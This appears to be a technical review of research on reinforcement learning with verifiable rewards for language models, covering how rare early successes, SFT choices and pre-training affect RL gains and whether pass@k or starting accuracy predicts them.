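| 64 | 4,720 | 36,100 |
| 256 | 9,700 | 39,700 |

### Larger groups, repeated problems and restarts

Larger groups lower the count because a group with several successes still counts only once. In the table, this matters at a 1% success chance but hardly at all at 0.1%. The effect was much stronger in the game. With the most common switch, 9 of 10 runs took off at group sizes of 4 and 16 each, but only 3 of 10 did at 64 and 1 of 10 at 256, although every run made the same number of attempts.

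This is because a run with larger groups covers fewer problems. With groups of 256, the budget covered only 400 problems, and the rule had changed in about 20 of them (5%). The hammer could therefore win in only about 20 groups, well short of 35, however many attempts each contained.

All 10 runs took off when each of the same 400 problems appeared eight times. Each repeat forms a new group of attempts, which gives another chance of a success. Because this test also used eight times as many attempts, a second test kept the number of groups fixed and varied only the number of different problems. Of the 10 runs at each setting, 6 took off when each problem appeared once or 4 times, 8 when it appeared 8 times, and all 10 when it appeared 32 or 64 times. Based on the number of groups alone, about 6 should have taken off at every setting.

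The count was too low here because it uses the success rate from before training, and that rate rises as the model practises. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch had grown about sixfold on problems the model had seen eight times and about 2.5-fold on new problems. In runs without repeats, it had fallen to 0.7 times its starting value. Repetition therefore helped the model keep its early progress until it had more successes.

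When the switch appeared in 1 in 232 attempts, no run had taken off on the usual budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as many attempts, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. By the same count, if the switch were ten times rarer, a run would need about 40 times the usual budget for an even chance of taking off.

Splitting the same training budget into more runs from the base model made success less likely. A single run began improving rapidly in 9 of 10 cases. With 2, 4 and 8 runs, at least one did so in 7, 5 and 3 of 10 cases, respectively. Each restart discarded any progress the previous run had made.

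### Does the threshold of 35 apply elsewhere?

The threshold of 35 successful groups depends on the training recipe. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed the recipe in twelve ways and found that training with a lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer required two to three times as many successful groups. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, raised the requirement by about half. Model size made no detectable difference, but the models had only 1.3 to 85 million parameters. In all the settings, the number of successful groups predicted take-off better than the number of successful attempts or the number of different problems solved. However, a curve fitted to some recipes failed to predict others outside the range it covered.

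These results come from one toy world with a single skill to learn. The researchers wanted to repeat the test with OLMo-3-7B, an open model with ordinary pre-training, but it won only 60% of the normal games, mostly because it gave invalid commands. Successes may not add up the same way in mathematics, where solving a geometry problem may do little to help with number theory. It is reasonable to estimate the number of successful groups before a run in other settings, but not to reuse the figure of 35.

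Some evidence about luck comes from a larger model. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 problems, then continued training twice from the same checkpoint, changing only the random draws. One test set had 134 problems that the checkpoint had failed in all 64 attempts. Averaged over three runs, one continuation solved 12 of them and the other 8.3. On AIME 2025, the figures were 2.7 and 2.0 of 20 such problems.

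These differences are small, and results on the training problems show how noisy the measure is. In one continuation, 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved and 116 went from solved to unsolved. In the other, the counts were 118 and 103, so the continuation with more newly solved problems had the smaller net gain (4 versus 15). The comparison fits the idea that sampling luck matters, but the effect is much smaller than the all-or-nothing split in the game.

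### The minimum cost of a rare success

The count applies to only one algorithm. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) asked whether a better algorithm could avoid the difficulty caused by rare successes. Their answer depends on the base model's coverage, which they measure with a coverage coefficient. This is the largest ratio, across all possible responses, of a response's probability under the ideal trained model to its probability under the base model. A high coefficient therefore means poor coverage.

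For a single problem, the coefficient is directly related to the log-odds formula in the previous section. Every correct response has the same ratio, q/p, where p is the success rate before training and q is the ideal rate after it. If RL would ideally raise the success rate on a problem from 1% to 35.5%, the coefficient is 35.5. It cannot exceed 1/p, the average number of attempts the base model needs for one success.

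Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must either draw roughly as many responses as the coverage coefficient or have a large share of all possible responses graded, which is infeasible for long texts. The number of draws required has a ceiling that depends on the KL penalty and the size of the model. In their proof, there is one good response among a huge number of others. An algorithm can draw from the base model until that response turns up or search blindly through the model's possible settings, which takes exponentially longer as the number of dimensions grows.

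An algorithm can learn from few graded responses even if coverage is poor. SpannerSampling, a method from Foster and colleagues, does this by drawing many responses but obtaining rewards only for those that differ enough from earlier ones. This would help most where a human expert or a slow experiment provides the reward. In mathematics with automatic checking, grading takes little computation, and most of the computation goes to generating the responses.

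The proof covers a simplified class of models, roughly those in which only the last layer can change. It also uses a single prompt, so the model has no easier problems to learn from first. This is the main reason the result does not rule out progress on problems that a real model almost never solves.

### Training on the wrong successes

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study how the starting rate affects the number of training updates. In their model, a chain of thought has S steps, and at each step the language model chooses one of several operations it already knows. A checker sees only the final answer. Let p₀ be the lowest starting probability of the correct choice at any step. If p₀ is smaller than the error rate one is willing to accept, the number of updates that guarantees success grows as

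S² × log(S/p₀) / p₀².

Halving p₀ slightly more than quadruples this number. The number is an upper limit, so real training may be faster. It also leaves out much of the computation, because the method trains only on correct responses and keeps sampling until it has them. If a problem takes ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of making the right choice at each, it produces the whole correct chain about once in a thousand attempts. If no other chain passes the checker, each training example takes about a thousand samples.

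The guarantee applies only if, at every step, the correct choice makes a correct final answer more likely than the other choices do, by some minimum margin. Barzilai and colleagues give two examples in which this condition is weak or fails.

In the first case, the model must work out which of d bits determine a yes-or-no answer (the parity of a hidden subset). Any wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time, so the starting success rate is about 50%, which the previous section identified as the best rate for GRPO. But these successes contain almost no information about the right method, because the advantage of a correct choice is only 1/2^(d−1), or about one in half a million for 20 bits. Training can therefore take exponentially long.

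In the second example, training can get stuck below full accuracy. The prompt is the digit 1 or 2, equally likely, and the model then writes two digits, each 1 or 2. Writing 1 twice is always correct, writing 2 twice is correct only when the prompt is 1, and writing two different digits is always wrong. If the model starts with probability p₀ of writing 1 at each step, its success rate is p₀² + (1 − p₀)²/2. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training ends at a 100% success rate if p₀ is above 1/3 and at 50% if it is below.

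At p₀ = 0.4, the model starts with a success rate of 34% and reaches 100%. At p₀ = 0.2, it starts slightly higher, at 36%, but stops improving at 50%. More updates do not help the second model, because each one makes it more likely to use the inferior method. A low initial chance of using the right method can therefore prevent the model from learning it, even when the success rate is not low. The example is artificial, but the lucky guesses in the MATH experiments carried the same risk.

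### When a run sees no success at all

The researchers could calculate a chance of success in the game that was too small to observe, but in most real tasks the developer only sees that every attempt has failed. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on a task where the base model produced no correct samples. One was Dr. GRPO, and two others estimated how promising each intermediate step was. None of the four received any reward, and all finished with a success rate of zero. Running the two step-based methods about five times longer made no difference. When the base model started with a success rate of around 20%, all four methods learned the task.

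We would expect this from the successful-group count, but the result doesn't show whether training can never succeed or would succeed only after much longer. Five times the budget is a small increase if the success rate is one in a billion.

Developers can avoid the wait for a correct answer by changing the reward. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used programming tasks on which none of the base model's attempts passed all the tests. It first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, so partly correct programs received some reward. The rate of fully correct programs stayed below 1% in this phase, but that was enough for training to continue with the ordinary 0/1 reward. After a long plateau, the success rate jumped. Training with partial rewards alone levelled off early, so the second phase was also necessary.

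Easier problems can serve the same purpose. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses training on a mixture of short and long tasks. In its analysis, accuracy improves on the short tasks first. On each longer task, it stays near zero for an extended period, then rises quickly to near-perfect. During the plateau, most of the few rewards come from lucky guesses, which give the model no useful direction. A flat accuracy curve may therefore come before a sudden improvement, but during training it is hard to tell from one that will stay flat.

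### Zero successes and zero probability

Many papers describe problems as unsolvable for the base model when it has failed them in 8, 64 or 256 attempts. The true success rate may still be well above zero. The following table gives the highest success rate that remains plausible, meaning the rate at which such a run of failures would still happen one time in twenty:

| Attempts, all wrong | Highest plausible success rate |
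|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about training with 8 responses per problem. If the model has a 90% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, a group of 8 responses will contain no correct answer 93% of the time. The problems with zero successes in one training step are therefore a mixture of hard problems and moderately hard ones that the model happened to miss.

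When a model samples at temperature 1 without a top-p limit, every response has some probability. A top-p limit can reduce the chance of an unusual correct answer to exactly zero, so a model tested with this limit may be unable to solve a problem that it could solve in training without it.

### Unsolved problems that become solvable

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems for 20 epochs (passes through the set) and tested it on 976 problems from three other test sets. The base model had failed 265 of them in all 256 attempts. The trained model solved 70 of these at least once in 256 attempts after two epochs, and 38 after 20 epochs. None of the 265 was in the training set, so any real improvement must have come from training on other problems.

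Much of the change may be due to chance. Suppose a problem's success rate has not changed, and the model solves it once across two sets of 256 attempts, one before training and one after. That success is equally likely to fall in either set, so a single success after training is weak evidence that the rate rose. If there were five successes in total, all five would fall after training by chance only about 3% of the time. At two epochs, 27 of the 70 newly solved problems had at least two successes, and only 3 had five or more. Over all six checkpoints, 134 of the 265 problems had a success at some point, but only 11 ever reached five.

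RL can make some previously unsolved problems solvable, but in this run the model lost many more problems than it gained. Of the 711 problems that the base model had solved at least once, the final model failed 152 in all 256 attempts. The base model had solved 32 of those 152 five or more times, so bad luck is unlikely to explain those failures. A later section on the pass@k dispute discusses how to interpret such losses.

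Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, report a larger recovery. They followed 3,795 samples for which the model had failed all eight initial attempts. By the end of training, it had solved about 65% of them at least once. This figure is cumulative, so it can't fall, and repeated sampling would raise it even if the model didn't improve. If the model's success rate on a problem stayed at 2%, it would still have a 62% chance of solving it at least once in six further groups of eight attempts.

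The cumulative average score on these samples reached about 49%, which is harder to explain by luck than the first number. Samples that the model never solved contribute zero, so the solved ones must have averaged about six correct answers in eight, which means some learning evidently took place.

However, Ye and colleagues rewarded responses whose final answers agreed with others in the group, whether or not they were right, and gave an extra reward for using the required format. Groups without a correct answer could therefore still change the model. Some initial failures may also have been correct solutions in the wrong format. The result is good evidence that a model can still learn to solve a problem after eight failed attempts, but weak evidence of what GRPO can do with a 0/1 reward for correctness.

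### Learning from groups that all fail

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, but other algorithms can penalize those answers. The penalty shifts probability from them to other responses, including correct ones that the model has not yet produced.

Chen and colleagues tried this by updating the model only on problems with zero successes in eight responses. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on two difficult test sets. When they used only problems with higher success rates, pass@256 tended to fall, and it fell further at higher rates. In the MATH experiments from the previous section, GRPO runs on problems with eight failures lowered average scores. The two results are compatible because the algorithms treat all-wrong groups differently and pass@256 requires only one success in 256 attempts.

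The full method, which gives most of its weight to problems with no successes and some to those with one to three, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30, in a single run. On the other three test sets, it kept pass@256 within half a point of the base model's score, while ordinary GRPO lowered it. The tradeoff was a smaller gain in pass@1 on some sets.

Zhu and colleagues try to identify which failed attempts are promising. They found that when the model would soon start solving a problem, its failed attempts had more uncertainty in roughly the first fifth of the response, where it was still choosing between several ways to begin. Their method penalizes these failures more strongly, on the theory that the model can still easily switch to another approach. It raised pass@256 by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on AIME 2025, or about three and two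 more problems, respectively.

Concentrating on hard problems can make a model worse at easy ones. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pre-trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then applied GRPO. The more uneven the pre-training data, the more steps the model needed to learn the rare digits. Training mainly on the rare digits raised pass@k at first but later lowered it, because the model began to forget the common ones. In language models, they also found that hard problems most expanded the range of problems a model could solve, but that long training on them damaged performance on easy problems.

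In Chen and colleagues' main run, too, most newly solved problems appeared early and losses accumulated later. *Ring-Zero* (2026) also reports an early rise in pass@1024 for a trillion-parameter model, followed by a plateau while pass@1 kept climbing. When Chen and colleagues stopped a related method after 5 epochs instead of 20, pass@256 on one olympiad test set was higher (77.4% versus 73.7%), but pass@1 was lower (36.3% versus 38.5%).

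## Does a model's starting accuracy predict how much it gains?

Developers often have several versions of a model that they could train with RL, and a full run on each would be expensive. The version that is most accurate before RL is usually also the most accurate afterward if the versions differ mainly in the amount of pre-training, but it can end up the least accurate if they differ in their SFT. Even when a version with higher starting accuracy reliably ends up more accurate, it doesn't necessarily gain more, and most studies predict only final accuracy.

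Many of these studies report a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

### RL at successive points in pre-training

Bansal and colleagues pre-trained a 1B model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints during training. They applied GRPO to each checkpoint until it stopped improving, using grade-school problems modelled on those in GSM8K. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, GRPO raised GSM8K pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%, the gain listed in the first section. A common rule of thumb for a model of this size is 20 billion tokens. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone did as well as SFT followed by RL.

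The 18% comes from a successful run. For some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, runs with a different random seed failed to improve, and Bansal and colleagues left these out of their main results. In one failed run, the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful one, but on held-out problems the model earned only the small reward for using the required format. Its pass@1 on GSM8K barely rose and its pass@32 fell. The failures disappeared at 10 billion tokens. Similarly, in the tool-switching game in the previous section, whether a model with a low starting rate learned depended on chance.

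Bansal and colleagues tested whether larger groups of responses help a weak model, which produces few correct answers. They trained a 1B model on problems that it had solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts. Groups of 5 and groups of 64 led to about the same final accuracy, and the smaller groups needed much less computation.

Bansal and colleagues suggest using pass@k, which takes little compute to measure, to test whether RL will work, because checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. But this relation predicts a model's pass@k after RL rather than how much it gains. It also rests on few independent models, since the GSM8K checkpoints all come from one pre-training run and the MATH checkpoints come from three. Successive checkpoints of one run share most of their training, so the relation mainly shows that longer pre-training makes a model better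 both before and after RL.

The three pre-training runs allow a more direct comparison of gains. On MATH, RL alone did less for the original 1B model and stayed behind SFT followed by RL. Bansal and colleagues tried two changes:

- They pre-trained a 4B model on the same 50 billion tokens. As noted earlier, it gained no more than the 1B model despite its higher start.
- They pre-trained another 1B model with 10 billion extra tokens, most of them mathematics. Its gain was substantially larger, and RL alone now matched SFT.

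Relevant training text therefore increased the gain more than extra parameters did. Each change had only one pre-training run, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance. A later section looks at wider evidence on model size.

### Predicting the finish from pre-training loss

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess because it let them control everything their models learned. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on sequences of moves that explore possible continuations, and then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. The main RL analysis used 36 starting models in only four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

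For each run, Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to pass@1 as the amount of RL computation, C, increased:

pass@1 = R + B × log₁₀(C/C₀).

R is a model's score at a fixed amount of RL computation, C₀, and is used here as its final score. B is how much the score improves with each tenfold increase in RL computation.

The models' ranking after RL almost exactly matched their ranking by pre-training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts held-out games. The rank correlation between this loss and R was −0.93 for the smallest amount of RL computation and −0.99 for the largest. The loss predicted the starting score after SFT less well, with a rank correlation of −0.92 and more scatter around the fitted curve.

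The speed of the gain, B, depended more on the amount of pre-training text. It had a linear correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. In the fitted equations, ten times as many tokens add about 1.7 points to B, while ten times as many parameters add between 0.4 and 1.4 points. Because longer pre-training also raises the starting score, this partly supports the larger-gain claim, but only for puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the stronger models soon approached their ceiling and improved more slowly. Shen and colleagues show that an S-shaped learning curve would produce this pattern, since it is steepest halfway between the starting score and the ceiling.

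To check the equations, the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted its result from the others. The typical error was 1.0 point when they used the model's measured loss and 1.9 points when they estimated the loss from the model's size and number of training tokens. When they left out every run of the largest size, the error for that size was 4.8 points, so the equations are less reliable for models larger than those they were fitted to.

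When the total computing budget is fixed, improving the starting model with more pre-training also leaves less compute for RL. Shen and colleagues found that when the budget was small, using nearly all of it for pre-training gave the best results, because extra RL could not make up for a weak start. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

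The average scores combine different effects on easy and hard puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves more often. This helps explain why pass@1 rose for the larger models while pass@16 hardly changed.

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment in mathematics with a 1B language model and again found that checkpoints with lower loss reached higher final performance, and that those with more pre-training tokens improved faster. The 14 checkpoints had between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pre-training but came from one main run, so they count as one independent model.

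In a second chess study, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) compared fine-tuning data instead of pre-training. They trained a 7B language model on different kinds of chess data and found that several measurements after SFT, including chess performance, hallucination rates and reasoning quality, predicted performance after RL. Again, the measurements predicted final performance, not how much RL added. Training the model to name the best move directly gave the best results, but after RL the model's written reasoning did not match the move it chose.

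### A high correlation with the finish and none with the gain

A smaller experiment separates final accuracy from gain more clearly. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. The test problems required sequences of two to four operations that included both. Qu gave each model different amounts of practice at the separate operations and at combining them, which produced 18 starting checkpoints. Qu then applied the same GRPO training to each checkpoint with three random seeds.

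Nine checkpoints solved at least one test problem before RL:

| Base model | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.1% | 23.4% | 23 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.3% | 17.2% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5% | 39.9% | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6% | 31.1% | 27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.4% | 45.2% | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.2% | 86.8% | 68 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 54.8% | 97.9% | 43 |
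| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.1% | 98.8% | 24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 96.0% | 98.9% | 3 |

In this table, the starting score almost perfectly predicts the final score (rank correlation 0.97) but barely predicts the gain in points (0.07). The largest gain came from a starting score of 19.2%, and the smallest from 96.0%, which left little room to improve. When the gain is measured in log-odds, its correlation with the starting score is −0.70, because the models that started near zero changed the most. These figures come from only three base models and an artificial task.

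The other nine checkpoints solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. Eight of them gained nothing from RL, including two that could perform each of the two operations perfectly on its own. The ninth, a Gemma checkpoint, rose to 47.6% on average. Qu later found that before RL it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. RL depends on the success rate on the training problems, and a test set can miss the rare successes that get learning started.

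The Qwen2.5 checkpoint that started at 0.5% finished above the one that started at 4.6%, which is also an exception to the usual order in the table. The checkpoint that started lower had solved slightly more of the problems at least once in 64 attempts (9.3% versus 7.3%). Such reversals are more common and larger between models with different SFT.

### When the best SFT score misleads

Developers commonly fine-tune several versions of a model and give the most accurate one to the RL stage. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice on mathematics with models of up to 12B parameters. In one set of experiments, they varied how many examples they used for SFT and how many times they repeated them. In another, they varied which examples they used, such as only the shortest or only the longest solutions. They then trained every version with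 GRPO and measured average pass@1 on seven benchmarks.

They compared three ways of predicting the finish: pass@1 after SFT, pass@64 after SFT, and loss on held-out SFT examples. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual finishes:

| Base model and what varied in SFT | Versions | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, amount and repetition | 16 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
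| Mistral-NeMo-12B, amount and repetition | 10 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Llama3-8B, choice of examples | 17 | 0.69 | 0.94 | not comparable |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B, choice of examples | 12 | 0.70 | 0.98 | not comparable |

Pass@1 after SFT was still a useful guide, but in some of the cases that matter most it was higher for versions that did worse after RL. Repeating the same examples kept raising the SFT score after it had stopped improving the score after RL. In one comparison on MATH-500, a version trained on more varied examples without repetition scored 5% lower after SFT and 5.9% higher after RL. Training on short solutions also raised the SFT score quickly but prepared the model poorly for RL. On a third base model, Qwen3-4B, SFT greatly raised the score before RL but usually left the score after RL unchanged or lowered it.

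A model trained on the same examples too many times begins to memorize them, and its loss on held-out examples rises. Kang and colleagues found that versions with a higher held-out loss gained less from RL, so this loss predicted both the gain and the final accuracy. It cannot rank versions trained on different kinds of examples, because the held-out set resembles some of the training sets more than others.

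Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models, but each correlation was calculated from only 10 to 17 versions, all trained from two base models. The correlations for the choice of examples are averages over three groups with similar training budgets. Each group has only about four versions of Mistral, so its correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks. The reported accuracy after RL is also the best result among several runs and checkpoints, so it is higher than a developer should expect from a single run.

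### A negative correlation with starting accuracy

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found a case where choosing by pass@1 picked the worst starting point. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a programming model, for up to 5.8 passes through 5,000 problems. They then applied 400 steps of GRPO to five checkpoints and repeated the experiment with three random seeds:

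| SFT passes | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@64 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 93.2% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 90.1% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 90.7% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 90.2% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 89.7% | 48.1% |

Before RL, pass@1 had a rank correlation of −0.75 with the highest pass@10 during RL, while pass@64 had one of about +0.6. All 15 observations come from one base model, and the correlations can't separate the effect of pass@1 from that of SFT length. Pass@1 differed by less than four points across the five checkpoints, and anything else that rises with longer SFT would have shown a similar negative correlation.

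Aphale and Liu scored each run by its peak accuracy on a set of 40 problems with 20 samples each, not by its final accuracy or its gain. They also measured pass@10 before and after RL, with 128 samples per problem. By that measure, the checkpoints finished between 55.3% and 64.3%, a much narrower range than that of the peaks. The longest SFT still came last, but the best result came from 1.9 passes of SFT instead of 1.0. Pass@10 fell during RL at every SFT length, by between 1.7 and 14.8 points. The evidence that too much SFT did harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how much harm it did.

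The reversal did not occur in a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Its pass@1 before RL was 35% to 41%, depending on the length of SFT, and its pass@10 after RL was 84.1% to 88.4% across the four lengths tested. The four versions ranked in the same order by pass@10 before and after RL.

### How SFT narrows the range of answers

SFT raises the probability of the example solutions. Probabilities sum to one, so other responses must become less likely, including correct solutions that aren't in the examples. This can improve pass@1 if the examples use a method that works on most problems. But RL can reinforce only what the model samples, so it will improve the model less if the model stops sampling the methods that would solve the remaining problems.

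Suppose a model solves every problem 30% of the time. After more SFT, it solves half the problems 80% of the time and the other half never. Pass@1 rises from 30% to 40%, but pass@64 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. With groups of 8, the share of groups containing both correct and incorrect answers drops from 94% to 42%. If RL raised accuracy to 100% on every problem the model sometimes solves, without improving it on the others, the original model would finish at 100% and the model with more SFT at 50%.

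*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) produced this narrowing in a small model that finds paths through a network. Pre-training taught the model to choose among eight valid paths. Each SFT example had only one correct path, set by one rule in most examples and by a different rule in the rest. Standard SFT concentrated the model on the more common rule. This gave the highest pass@1 but a lower pass@8 than three methods that stopped training on examples the model had already learned.

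Malladi and colleagues then tested whether a wider range of answers actually helps RL. Their method, TailSFT, compares the current loss on each SFT example with the loss at the start, and skips the examples that have improved the most. They fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B on three sets of programming examples, with standard SFT and with TailSFT, and gave every version the same GRPO training. The results on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, were:

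| SFT examples | Method | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | Standard | 53.0% | 74.7% | 69.6% | 16.5 |
| BigCode | TailSFT | 51.4% | 78.8% | 73.5% | 22.1 |
| Magicoder | Standard | 55.4% | 75.3% | 70.5% | 15.2 |
| Magicoder | TailSFT | 54.6% | 78.7% | 73.2% | 18.6 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | Standard | 58.3% | 81.2% | 74.7% | 16.4 |
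| OpenCodeInstruct | TailSFT | 55.8% | 82.4% | 76.3% | 20.5 |

On each set of examples, the TailSFT version had a lower pass@1 and a higher pass@16 before RL than the standard version, then gained more and finished higher. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because Malladi and colleagues changed only the SFT method in each comparison, although all six versions come from one base model. Among the three standard versions, a higher pass@1 before RL still went with a higher finish. So starting accuracy can correctly rank data sets by how high the model finishes, yet misrank two ways of training on the same data.

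*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports a related result for models that control robots. It finds that, among checkpoints with similar pass@1, pass@k at large k better predicts performance after RL. Later checkpoints had lost some pass@k as they fitted their training examples more closely.

Aphale and Liu measured narrowing through entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. In their programming model, entropy fell from 0.227 after one pass of SFT to 0.120 after 5.8 passes. Entropy had a rank correlation of +0.69 with the RL outcome. They argue that a model with low entropy produces nearly identical answers, which leaves GRPO with few differences in reward to learn from. The checkpoint with the longest SFT fell to a pass@1 of 2% during RL, and at that rate about 85% of groups of 8 answers contain no correct one.

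This explains why the run did not recover, but it is a weaker explanation of why the run failed. At the starting rate of 18.7%, the same formula gives mixed groups about 81% of the time, so the model had plenty of signal at first. Raising the entropy did not fix the problem. Aphale and Liu repeated the longest SFT with label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability on every token. Pass@1 before RL rose to 60.0%, the highest in the study, but pass@10 never exceeded 21.4% in tests during RL. They tried this with only one seed. They attribute the failure to label smoothing spreading probability over arbitrary tokens rather than over other plausible solutions.

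### Equal pass@k, different finishes

Pass@k can also fail to distinguish between good and bad starting points. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, prepared Qwen3-8B for RL in two ways. One was SFT on correct solutions from a larger model. The other was on-policy distillation, in which the smaller model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the larger model would assign to each next token. They gave both versions and the original model the same RL training and averaged the scores over eight text benchmarks:

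| Starting model | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 36.5 | 51.9 | 15.4 |
| After SFT | 37.8 | 47.5 | 9.7 |
| After on-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 | 22.2 |

The SFT version started with the highest accuracy and finished with the lowest, which fits the narrowing explanation. Its entropy at words associated with reasoning was 0.24, compared with 0.97 for the original model and 1.05 for the distilled one.

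The original and distilled models are harder to tell apart. On 1,024 problems from the RL training pool, the original model had a pass@1 of 18.4% and a pass@64 of 80.4%, compared with 19.3% and 80.0% for the distilled model. An estimated 54% of groups of 8 would be mixed for either model, yet the distilled model finished 7.3 points higher. Dong and colleagues measured pass@k on the problems that RL would use, so a mismatch between training and test problems, as in Qu's Gemma example, is unlikely to explain the gap.

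They suggest that distillation moved the model's probabilities closer to those of the stronger model while keeping alternative ways of reasoning available. The measurements are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment does not rule out others. Pass@k counts how many problems a model can solve within k attempts, not how it solves them. Two models could therefore have the same pass@k even if one uses methods that RL can improve further and the other uses methods that carry over poorly to new problems.

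The pattern changed in a second experiment, with a model that also processes images. The SFT version started lowest, at 52.9, and gained the most, 8.4 points, but finished slightly below the others. Among the three versions, those with higher starting scores finished higher but gained less. Each experiment compares only three versions of one base model, so these patterns are unlikely to be general rules. Two variants of distillation in the image experiment had the same pass@64 before RL, 92.7%, but the one with the slightly lower starting score, 60.2 instead of 60.7, finished 1.9 points higher.

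## Does a problem's starting success rate predict its own gain?

A model's average accuracy before RL combines problems it nearly always solves with problems it almost never solves, and training can change their success rates in different directions. One model solved two problems equally often before RL, but afterwards it solved one 82% of the time and the other never. The idealized log-odds formula can't produce this result because it gives every problem the same shift in log-odds, so problems with the same starting rate also end at the same rate.

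### The dispute over pass@k

Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models beat base models at k = 1 but fall behind them at large k. Much of the evidence on individual problems comes from the debate over this crossover. In a 7B model, Yue and colleagues also found that RL left more problems with success rates near 100%, fewer with rates of 10% or 20%, and more with a rate of exactly zero. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the RL model solved. They concluded that RL only sharpens what the base model can already do, and that the model loses the ability to solve some problems.

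Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that a base model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are likely. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one response has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. An 8B-parameter language model judged the reasoning. The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, on ordinary pass@k, but the RL model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The effect was small on the easier MATH-500 and AMC 2023 sets, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics questions.

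This reply depends on the judge, which could penalize the base model unfairly if it rejects valid but unusual reasoning. Wen and colleagues did check some of its rejections by hand. Yue and colleagues had also anticipated the objection, and read solutions to AIME 2024 problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six such problems, and the RL model for four of six. The sample is tiny, but the results don't suggest that the base model's successes were mostly guesses.

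Programming is a better test because a model can rarely guess a program that passes every test case. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, an RL-trained model, beat its base model on most versions of the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark, even with many attempts per problem (large k). Yue and colleagues had studied other models and found that the base model could overtake the RL-trained one on programming problems as k grew. Whether the base model overtakes therefore seems to depend on the model and its training.

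### Which crossovers hold up?

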